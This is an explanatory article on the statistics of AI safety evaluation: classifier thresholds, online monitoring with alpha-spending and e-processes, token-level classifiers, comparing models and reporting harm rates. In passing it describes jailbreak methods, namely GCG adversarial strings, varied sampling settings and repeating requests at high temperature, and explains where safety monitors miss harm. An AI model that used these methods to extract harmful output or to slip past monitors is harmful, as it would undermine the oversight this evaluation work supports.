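For verifiers that give scores, this effect seems to come from the threshold. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed more wrong answers from the stronger of two Llama models than from the weaker one. After Iyengar reset the threshold so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only 9 did. A developer who replaces a model should measure the safety classifier's misses again instead of keeping the old threshold.

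Top-score selection isn't consistently better than accept-or-reject selection. On one set of mathematics problems, choosing the output with the highest combined score gave a correct answer 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for language-model judges that accepted or rejected answers. On the science questions of GPQA, the same scoring method reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call.

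Extra judges don't always help either. On the mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges, and taking the majority of nine judge calls barely changed the results. On GPQA, however, nine calls raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidate answers. A developer can find out whether extra judges help by testing the selection rule on labelled outputs before deploying it.

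## Sampling with no fixed number of outputs

A monitor on a deployed chatbot scores outputs for as long as people use the service, so there is no fixed n to put into the Bonferroni limit F/n. If the monitor keeps one fixed threshold, it will eventually flag a safe output, and a better classifier only delays this. With f = 1% and independent outputs, the first false flag comes at the 100th safe output on average, and half the time it comes within the first 69.

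### Stopping at the first flag

Many attack tests also have no fixed n, because the tester stops at the first flag. Suppose the classifier flags 1% of the outputs for a prompt, and the tester stops at output N and reports a flag rate of 1/N. A flag on the second output gives an estimate of 50%, and one on the 200th gives 0.5%. The high estimates outweigh the low ones, and the average estimate is p ln(1/p)/(1 − p), where p is the true flag rate. For p = 1%, the average is 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate.

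The combinatorial estimator for stored outputs has the same problem, because it assumes the tester fixed M in advance. With p = 1% and a maximum of 100 outputs, treating each stopped sample as a complete set gives an average estimate of about 25% for the aggregate rate at n = 10, compared with a true rate of 9.6%.

Pooling outputs across prompts can reverse the bias. In the earlier example, 10% of prompts have a flag rate of 10% and the rest have none, so the mean rate is 1%. If the tester stops at the first flag or after 100 outputs, the prompts with a 10% flag rate contribute about ten outputs each on average, and the others contribute 100. Dividing all flags by all outputs gives 0.11%, while averaging the ratio for each prompt gives 2.6%.

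A tester who stops sampling each prompt at its first flag can still calculate the aggregate flag rate, provided that every prompt has the same maximum number of outputs. The tester records the position of each first flag and counts the share of prompts whose first flag came at or before output n. To estimate the rate per output, the tester can sample until the k-th flag, for a k of at least 2 chosen in advance, and report (k − 1)/(N − 1), where N is the number of outputs sampled. J. B. S. Haldane showed in 1945 that this estimate is unbiased.

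### Spending the permitted error over time

For an endless stream, a tester can divide the permitted error F unequally, so that the shares for all future outputs add up to F. One such rule flags output t if its p-value is at most

F × 6/(π²t²).

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so the limits add up to F. By the union bound, the probability of ever raising a false flag is at most F, no matter how the outputs depend on one another. Tian and Ramdas (2019), in *Online control of the familywise error rate*, call this method alpha-spending and use this sequence in their simulations. Bonferroni is the special case that gives 1/n of the budget to each of the first n tests and nothing to later ones, as *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (2026) points out.

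The limit falls quickly, so the first output uses 61% of the budget and the first ten use 94%. From the eighth output on, the limit is stricter than the Bonferroni limit for a batch of 100. The table is for F = 5% and the earlier classifier, whose harmful outputs score three standard deviations higher on average than safe ones. The last column gives the number of safe outputs needed for a conformal p-value small enough to trigger a flag.

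| Output t | Permitted false-flag rate | Sensitivity | Calibration outputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.04% | 87% | 32 |
| 10 | 0.0304% | 33% | 3,289 |
| 100 | 0.000304% | 6% | About 329,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000304% | 0.8% | About 33 million |

If ten harmful outputs are scattered at random among the first 1,000, this rule catches at least one of them less than 30% of the time, compared with 87% for Bonferroni with n fixed at 1,000. The rule is also slow to detect a late failure. If a model behaves safely for 1,000 outputs and then starts producing harmful outputs 10% of the time, the first true flag takes more than 1,000 further outputs on average.

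Allocating F by day helps if the tester can cap daily traffic. With at most 1,000 outputs a day, day d gets F × 6/(π²d²), divided equally among that day's outputs. By the end of day 30, the limit per output is 1,000 times as high as under the original rule, although it still shrinks towards zero.

Refining the formula helps less. Tian and Ramdas found that an online version of the Šidák correction barely improved on alpha-spending. Their adaptive method, ADDIS-Spending, did much better, but its basic form requires independent p-values. Part of its advantage also depends on many null hypotheses being false, which would not be the case when monitoring for rare harm.

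### E-processes

Alpha-spending tests each output separately, whereas an e-process tests one hypothesis about the whole stream, such as "the flag rate is no higher than f". It accumulates evidence against that hypothesis as a nonnegative number that starts at 1. If the hypothesis is true, the number's expected value is at most 1 whenever the tester chooses to stop.

Suppose the baseline flag rate f is 1% and the tester wants to detect a rise to 5%. Each flag multiplies the evidence by 5%/1% = 5, and each unflagged output multiplies it by 95%/99%, or about 0.96. If the true flag rate is 1%, the expected factor is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (95/99) = 1, as in a bet at fair odds.

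The tester raises an alarm when the evidence reaches 1/F, which is 20 for F = 5%. By Ville's inequality, the probability of ever reaching 1/F is at most F if the hypothesis is true. To see why, suppose the tester stops at 20. If more than 5% of safe streams reached 20, those streams alone would contribute more than 0.05 × 20 = 1 to the expected evidence, which can't exceed 1. The tester can therefore check after every output and stop at any time, for any reason, without raising the probability of a false alarm above F.

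In this example, two flags trigger an alarm if they come within the first seven outputs. If the flag rate is 5% from the start, the average wait for an alarm is between 73 and 112 outputs. The test is suited to detecting that a model has started to produce harmful outputs regularly. It usually misses a single harmful output, because one flag multiplies the evidence by only 5.

A long safe period also delays the alarm, since every unflagged output reduces the evidence. In the earlier example, a model produces 1,000 safe outputs and then fails, producing harm 10% of the time. With s = 75%, its flag rate rises to 8.4% after the failure, and the e-process takes roughly another 290 outputs to raise an alarm. That is much faster than alpha-spending, but most of the delay comes from recovering the evidence lost during the safe period.

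Combining the two methods shortens the delay. The tester starts a new e-process every 100 outputs, gives the j-th one the weight 6/(π²j²), and raises an alarm when the weighted sum reaches 20. The weights add up to 1, so Ville's inequality still applies. The process that starts at output 1,001 has a weight of only 0.5%, but it has no earlier losses to recover, so the delay falls to roughly 90 outputs.

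The guarantee requires the flag probability to be at most f after any history of safe outputs. An average flag rate of f across prompts isn't enough if many outputs come from one prompt, since the classifier may err far more often on that prompt. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes another way to lose the guarantee. Its betting test compares scores with a reference mean that must be known exactly, but the evaluation estimated that mean from 500 scores. The paper also found that a different monitor, which compares recent scores with a reference sample, raised false alarms 5.4 times as often on mixed traffic until it was recalibrated on representative data.

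Even a valid e-process limits only false alarms about the signal it monitors. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) notes that the guarantee for a method that ends a model's reasoning early doesn't limit the chance of a wrong answer. For a safety classifier, an alarm is evidence of a higher flag rate, which could come from more harmful outputs or from a new topic that the classifier misjudges.

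### Controlling false discoveries online

A monitor that runs for years will eventually raise a false flag unless it becomes so strict that it flags almost nothing. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" for the point at which alpha-spending can reject almost nothing. If reviewers handle each flag separately and can tolerate some mistakes, limiting the false discovery rate makes more sense than controlling family-wise error.

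*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes a family of methods that began with Dean Foster and Robert Stine's alpha-investing in 2008. The tester starts with an error budget and uses part of it on each test. Each rejection, here a flag, adds to the budget. This works because the false discovery rate concerns false flags as a share of all flags, so more flags leave room for more false ones. As long as flags keep coming, the limits for individual tests need not shrink to zero.

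This approach suits a service that steadily receives real attacks, but it helps little when harm is rare. When no outputs are harmful, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, so the method must be about as strict as alpha-spending until the first flag. Its significance level for each output can therefore decline in the same way before it catches anything.

False flags also refill the budget, because the method counts every flag, confirmed or not. A run of false flags on chemistry questions could therefore loosen the limits for the questions that follow. Independence makes such runs unlikely, and *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON Under Positive, Local Dependence* (2021) notes that the existing proofs for two leading methods required it. Weaker assumptions were enough for a modified rate, which divides the expected number of false flags by the expected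 number of flags. Several outputs from one prompt would usually not be independent.

### Monitoring one conversation at a time

A fixed threshold can still work if each stream ends. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, for example, sets one threshold for a whole answer or conversation and applies it to another model's running estimate of the probability that the text so far is safe.

The paper gives two limits on the false-alarm rate for sequences from the same source as the calibration set. The first holds on average over possible calibration sets and needs at least 19 safe sequences for a 5% level. The second holds for all but a small share of calibration sets but requires a stricter threshold. A tester can instead use the method to limit missed harm.

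The researchers compared these monitors with two versions of a method based on e-processes from *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025). At each step, the method estimates how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed sequence than in a successful one. If this ratio were exact, it would be an e-process, and an alarm at 1/F would need no further calibration. Because the ratio is estimated, *E-valuator* also includes a version that sets the threshold from the highest ratio in each successful calibration sequence. For 90% confidence in a 5% false-alarm rate, this version needs 45 successful sequences, the same as the number of clean batches in the earlier calculation.

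The first experiment tested the monitors on Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B as they solved mathematics problems step by step. The e-process with the uncalibrated 1/F threshold exceeded its permitted false-alarm rates of 5% and 10% on Mistral. The other three monitors met their guarantees. The fixed thresholds caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated e-process, but sooner, about halfway through the solution.

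The safety experiments used conversations from Anthropic's red-teaming data and single answers from the FineHarm dataset. All the monitors kept false alarms under control. They caught nearly all harmful answers in FineHarm, using a scoring model trained for that dataset, but less than 80% of successful attacks in the red-teaming data, using scores from Llama Guard. The quality of the scores evidently mattered more than the choice between a threshold and an e-process.

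The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so at a level of 5%, a monitor would interrupt about 50 of every 1,000 safe conversations. This rate could also rise if users hold longer conversations than those in the calibration set.

### How long until the first unsafe output?

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, turn the problem round and predict how many outputs a prompt can produce before the first unsafe one. If each output is independently unsafe with probability p, the position T of the first unsafe output follows a geometric distribution:

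P(T ≥ L) = (1 − p)^(L−1).

At p = 1%, the average T is 100, but the largest L that T reaches with 90% probability is only 11. At p = 0.01%, this L is 1,054. A developer could use this bound to limit the number of retries or to apply stricter checks to risky prompts.

Many prompts produce no unsafe output in the sample. A tester who draws 500 safe outputs knows only that T is greater than 500. Leaving such prompts out, or recording T as 500, would make the model look less safe than it is. Statisticians call these observations censored, and the same problem arises in medical studies when patients are still alive at the end.

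Davidov and colleagues first train a model to predict a range of possible bounds for each prompt. They then calibrate it on new prompts in three steps:

1. Before sampling, they give each prompt a budget, which is either a predicted bound, up to a fixed maximum, or zero. A random draw decides which, with probabilities chosen to make good use of the total budget.
2. They sample each selected prompt until the first unsafe output or the end of its budget. This shows whether T fell short of any candidate bound within the budget, even if T itself remains unknown.
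3. They weight each result by the inverse of the prompt's chance of selection, so a prompt with a one-in-four chance counts four times. They then choose the least cautious setting at which the weighted share of failures stays within 10%.

With high probability over the calibration data, about 90% of new prompts from the same source then reach their bounds without an unsafe output. The maximum shortfall from 90% shrinks as the calibration set grows. The geometric distribution is the simplest case, but the guarantee also holds when outputs from the same prompt depend on one another. It doesn't extend to subgroups, so prompts with unusually high bounds, which a developer would be most inclined to trust, could fail more than 10% of the time.

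The main experiment used 99,442 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts and about 30 million completions by Llama 3.2 1B. The method came close to 90% at every budget, while a simpler way of allocating the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small. The experiment treated labels from the Detoxify classifier as correct, so the bounds apply to the first flag, whether or not that flag is right. With a classifier at f = 1%, even a perfectly safe model would get a bound of about 11.

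### One response as a family of tokens

The multiple comparisons problem can arise within a single output if the classifier scores every token. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes a classifier that reads an answer as the model writes it and estimates after each token whether the text so far is unsafe. It flags the answer if one estimate reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70, and later tokens can't reverse the flag. The first condition can catch very short harmful answers, and the second catches answers that gradually become harmful.

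If each token in a safe answer had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering the rule, a 500-token answer would get a false flag 4.9% of the time and a 2,000-token answer 18% of the time. But neighbouring estimates are strongly correlated because they depend on nearly the same text, so a tester can't calculate the rate for an answer from the rate per token.

The tester should instead run the complete rule on safe answers of realistic length. The share of these answers in which the rule fires at any point is f, and the corresponding share of harmful answers is s. For a batch, the tester lowers f to F/n or calibrates on whole batches, as with any other classifier.

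Lenin and colleagues report that, over 12,347 answers from six English benchmarks, the rule flagged 14.3% of safe answers and missed 19.5% of harmful ones. With f = 14.3%, a batch of ten independent safe answers would have a 79% chance of at least one false flag. To keep F at 5% for such a batch, f would have to be 0.5%. The false-flag rate also ranged from 0% on HarmBench to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0, so the right thresholds would depend heavily on the prompts.

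They chose the two thresholds that gave the best F1 score, which balances precision and sensitivity, on the benchmarks themselves. When they chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half, F1 fell only from 83.6 to 83.3. But they had already used the classifier's errors on these benchmarks to design extra training data, so this check tests only the choice of thresholds. Performance on unfamiliar data could be worse.

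An early version also judged answers largely by their prompts. Lenin and colleagues tested it on 332 pairs of answers. Each pair shared a prompt, and one answer was safe while the other turned harmful partway through. The classifier flagged only the harmful answer in 13.9% of pairs and both answers in 45.8%. On the harmful answers, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. A classifier with this fault would tend to flag every safe output in a batch or none, giving a high ρ. Extra training on matched pairs reduced the fault. Averaging the retrained model with the original gave the best benchmark results but brought some of the fault back.

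## Comparing models and reporting the rate

A tester can compare the aggregate flag rates of two models only if both tests used the same n, threshold, sampling settings, prompts and judge. The judge's error rates, f and s, must also be about the same for both models.

Chouldechova and colleagues group these requirements under two conditions. Conceptual coherence means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing. A medical trial fails this condition if it compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one. Measurement validity means that each rate measures its quantity accurately. A larger sample narrows the confidence intervals but can't make up for failing either condition.

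### One response against 392

Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a prompt. GCG succeeded on 31% of prompts, while Generation Exploitation, which varies the sampling settings, succeeded on 89%.

However, GCG got one response per prompt, while Generation Exploitation got 392, from which a scoring model picked the most promising. If each response to a prompt has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed. The gap between 31% and 89% therefore doesn't show which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 attempts too, using strings from different stages of its search.

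They also drew 49 responses per prompt at each of 49 sampling settings. With a single response, the success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but with 49 responses it rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the probability of success on many prompts but raised it from almost zero to a small value on others, and 49 attempts at a small probability often produce at least one success. Two testers using the same model, prompts and n could therefore publish quite different rates if they chose different temperatures. Even at the same temperature, the ranking of two models can change with n, as it did for Llama and Qwen in the tests with 10,000 outputs per request.

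In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2.0, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. The study that supplied the requests had tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts each, and the best reached 88% on this model. The judges were similar but not identical, so the two figures don't show whether the best attack beats simple repetition.

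The same requests show why the prompts have to match. Ten of them were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one. Seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. A model that sensibly answered the harmless requests would look less safe than one that refused them.

The tester also has to decide whether to count a model's safeguards as part of the model. For example, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with separate classifiers that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity uses. A test through the public service measures the model and these classifiers together, so its result isn't comparable with a test of an open-weight model running alone.

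### Equal models, unequal judge errors

Suppose two models each give harmful responses to half of all prompts, and a judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the measured rates can be 46% and 60%. These figures imply s = 76% and f = 16% for the first model, and s = 90% and f = 30% for the second. Equal accuracy doesn't make the measured rates comparable, because the judge can reach 80% with different mixtures of false flags and misses.

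Repeated sampling magnifies such differences. Suppose neither of two models ever produces harm, and the judge's f is 0.05% on one and 0.2% on the other. With one output per prompt, the gap of 0.15 percentage points would be almost impossible to detect. With 100 independent outputs per prompt, the aggregate flag rates are 4.9% and 18.1%, and the second model appears nearly four times as unsafe.

The choice of judge can change which of two models has the higher attack success rate. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. The judges may have applied different standards of harm, or at least one may have erred more on one model than on the other, but the rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

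### The case for relative comparison

Many evaluators accept that absolute rates are unreliable but still trust comparisons made on the same test, because the same flaws affect both models. The MLCommons grades rest on this idea. Anthropic's announcement *Claude 2* (2023) also compares models, describing the new one as "2x better" than Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. Anthropic used an automated test on a large set of harmful prompts, with regular manual checks, but the announcement gives no sample size or interval.

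The argument is partly right. If f and s are the same for both models and s is larger than f, a poor judge shrinks the gap between the models' expected flag rates per output but doesn't change which rate is higher.

Chouldechova and colleagues reply that a standard test doesn't guarantee equal error rates. This objection is decisive when the gap between models is small but much weaker when it is large. Suppose two models have aggregate rates of 20% and 40% at n = 100, and the first has a batch false-flag rate of 5% on safe prompts. If both models produced harm equally often, the second model's batch false-flag rate would have to be about 29%. A tester who runs safe prompts through both models and finds about 5% for each can therefore rule out false flags as the main cause of the gap. To rule out a difference in sensitivity, the tester would also have to label some harmful outputs from each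 model.

Comparisons between models also depend on n. If two models have per-output flag rates of 2% and 1%, their chances of at least one flag in 100 independent outputs are 87% and 63%. The ratio between the models' rates therefore falls from 2 at n = 1 to about 1.4 at n = 100.

Comparing models also takes more data than showing that one model's rate is below a limit, according to Kaur's single-author preprint of July 2026, from the research group of the security company APIsec. With one response per prompt, 299 clean responses are enough to show with 95% confidence that a model's harm rate is below 1%. Detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model, using a one-sided test at the 5% level. A test using AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts, would detect that fall only 23% of the time.

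Repeated sampling reduces the number of prompts needed, but not the number of outputs. If every prompt had the same rate and the classifier made no errors, flag rates of 1% and 0.5% per output would give a 63% and 39% chance of at least one flag per prompt at n = 100. About 50 prompts per model would then be enough to compare the models, but this would still require 5,000 outputs from each.

### Forty-five pairs of models

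Comparing every pair of models on a ten-model leaderboard takes 45 tests. If all ten models were equally safe, 45 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference 90% of the time (1 − 0.95^45).

The tests aren't independent, because each model appears in nine pairs, and one unlucky result can make a model look different from several others. If each model had its own set of prompts and the measured rates were roughly normally distributed, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 63%. Shared prompts add dependence, since an ambiguous prompt can raise several models' rates together. A tester who treats the results as separate samples overestimates the noise in each difference and may miss real differences.

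A paired test avoids this by comparing the models prompt by prompt. Suppose a tester draws 100 outputs from each of two models on the same 200 prompts and gets these results.

| Number of prompts | At least one flag for model B | No flag for model B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one flag for model A | 50 | 30 |
| No flag for model A | 10 | 110 |

The aggregate rates are 40% for model A and 30% for model B. The 160 prompts with the same result for both models provide no evidence about which one gets more flags. If the models were equally likely to get a flag, the other 40 prompts would split like coin tosses, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur only 0.22% of the time. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. An ordinary test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 3.6%.

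When the tester has stored more than n outputs per prompt, each prompt has an estimated rate instead of a yes or no. The tester can then bootstrap over prompts as before, keeping both models' outputs for a prompt together and recalculating the difference for each resample.

Whether 0.22% is small enough depends on how many comparisons the tester planned. With all 45 pairs, the Bonferroni limit is 0.11%, and the difference between A and B doesn't pass. If the tester had planned to compare only model A with each of the other nine, the limit would be 0.56%, and the difference would pass. The tester has to make this choice before seeing the results, because picking the largest gap from the whole leaderboard in effect compares all 45 pairs. Holm's procedure is more useful here than it was for batches, since the tester draws a separate conclusion about each pair and extra rejections matter.

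*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) tests how often AI agents do damage during routine tasks. Its main comparisons were registered in advance, and a further set of tests on leading models was labelled exploratory. The paper reports the exploratory results but leaves them out of the totals that support its main conclusions. It also gives a count and an interval for each task. For example, eight runs without damage have a 95% interval of 0% to 36.9%, and the table describes the result as "no damage observed" instead of calling the model safe.

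Testing each harm category separately multiplies the comparisons again. The study of 17 attacks covered eight models and 16 categories, with ten prompts in each category. Eight models make 28 pairs, so the Bonferroni limit within one category is 0.179%. Even if one model failed on all ten prompts and another on none, the McNemar p-value would be 0.195%, which is above the limit. No difference between two models in a single category could therefore be significant, and drawing more outputs per prompt wouldn't help, because there would still be only ten prompts. A tester with so few prompts per category should test the overall rate and use the category results only to suggest further tests.

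Missing verdicts can also break the pairing, because the two models may end up with verdicts on different sets of prompts. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) handles a similar problem when comparing judges. Its tables separate results on 73 shared items from results on each judge's own set, and an abstention does not count as a finding of no harm.

### Four prompts out of 328

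Even a single published rate can be hard to interpret if readers don't know what was counted. Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version* reported in 2023 that Anthropic had tested Claude 2 on 328 harmful prompts and counted four cases in which the model gave a harmful response. The article doesn't mention repeated sampling. According to Kaur, the Claude 2 model card states that Anthropic drew five responses per prompt at temperature 1 and counted a case if a response was judged more harmful than a fixed refusal.

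Four out of 328 prompts is 1.2%, and Kaur gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. Anthropic scored 1,640 responses, but the published count of four refers to prompts, so nobody can calculate the rate per response from it. Kaur argues that the rate per response matters more for deployment, because users receive individual responses.

If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, the four prompts contained between four and 20 harmful responses, so the rate per response was between 0.24% (4 of 1,640) and 1.22% (20 of 1,640). If a prompt counted only when most of its responses were harmful, other prompts could also have contained one or two harmful responses, and the rate could be higher than 1.22%. Kaur reports that about half of the sampled responses were affected in one of the four cases, which suggests that harmful responses were concentrated on certain prompts.

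The 1.2% is also an aggregate rate at n = 5, counting a prompt if any one of its five responses is harmful, so it isn't comparable with a rate from one response per prompt. Leaving sampling error aside, it could correspond to anything from 1.2% to about 22% at n = 100. It would stay at 1.2% if the same four prompts accounted for all the harm, and rise to about 22% if every prompt had the same small chance of producing a harmful response. Reporting the number of harmful responses for each prompt would have narrowed this range considerably.

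Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers suggests the problem is common. Only one result included both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total, and none of the documents described the dependence between responses. Readers can easily check the interval for Claude 2, but no one has independently confirmed the review yet.

### What to report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and harm category before using a clean result as evidence of safety. It covers the unit of analysis, the number of harmful cases, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between those responses. The developer would also report an exact interval on the original counts and a separate one that allows for the correlation. Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, since the design effect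 describes only the variance.

Other fields concern how well the test separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur recommends running the test on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. If an attack succeeds on 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. If the attack also succeeds on 85% of acceptable models, five independent failures cut the odds by a factor of only about 7.6. A high attack success rate is therefore weak evidence unless the tester also knows how often the attack seems to succeed on acceptable models.

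The template is thorough, but it has no field for the classifier's false-flag rate or for human checks of its flags, and an aggregate flag rate should be reported with both. A shorter list of six items covers most of what a reader needs if the tester also names the model, prompts, judge, threshold and sampling settings.

The table applies this list to an invented test of one model on 200 harmful prompts, with 100 outputs per prompt at temperature 1. The control is 200 harmless questions on the same subjects.

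| Item | Invented result |
|---|---|
| Aggregate flag rate at several n | 1.45% at n = 1, 8.6% at n = 10, 18.6% at n = 50, 25.0% at n = 100 |
| Flags per prompt | 0 flags on 150 prompts, 1 on 20, 2 on 10, 5 on 10, and 20 on 10 |
| Batch false-flag rate on safe prompts at the same n | 0.08% at n = 1, 0.8% at n = 10, 3.4% at n = 50, 6.0% at n = 100 |
| Correlation between outputs from one prompt | 0.13 for all flags, 0.006 for false flags on safe prompts |
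| Interval and method | 19% to 31% at n = 100, from a bootstrap over prompts |
| Flags checked by people | All 290 flags checked and 274 confirmed, with at least one confirmed flag on 41 prompts |

The flags per prompt are the most useful item to report, because a reader can use them to recalculate the whole curve up to n = 100, the correlation for all flags, and the interval. A reader could not calculate any of these from the aggregate rate of 25% alone.

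The last row shows why the tester should report confirmed prompts as well as confirmed flags. People confirmed 94% of the flags but only 82% of the 50 flagged prompts, because nine prompts had only false flags. The confirmed rate is 41 out of 200 prompts, or 20.5%. Correcting the 25% flagged rate for false flags on safe prompts gives 20.2%. Neither figure includes harm that the classifier missed, since nobody read the other 19,710 outputs.
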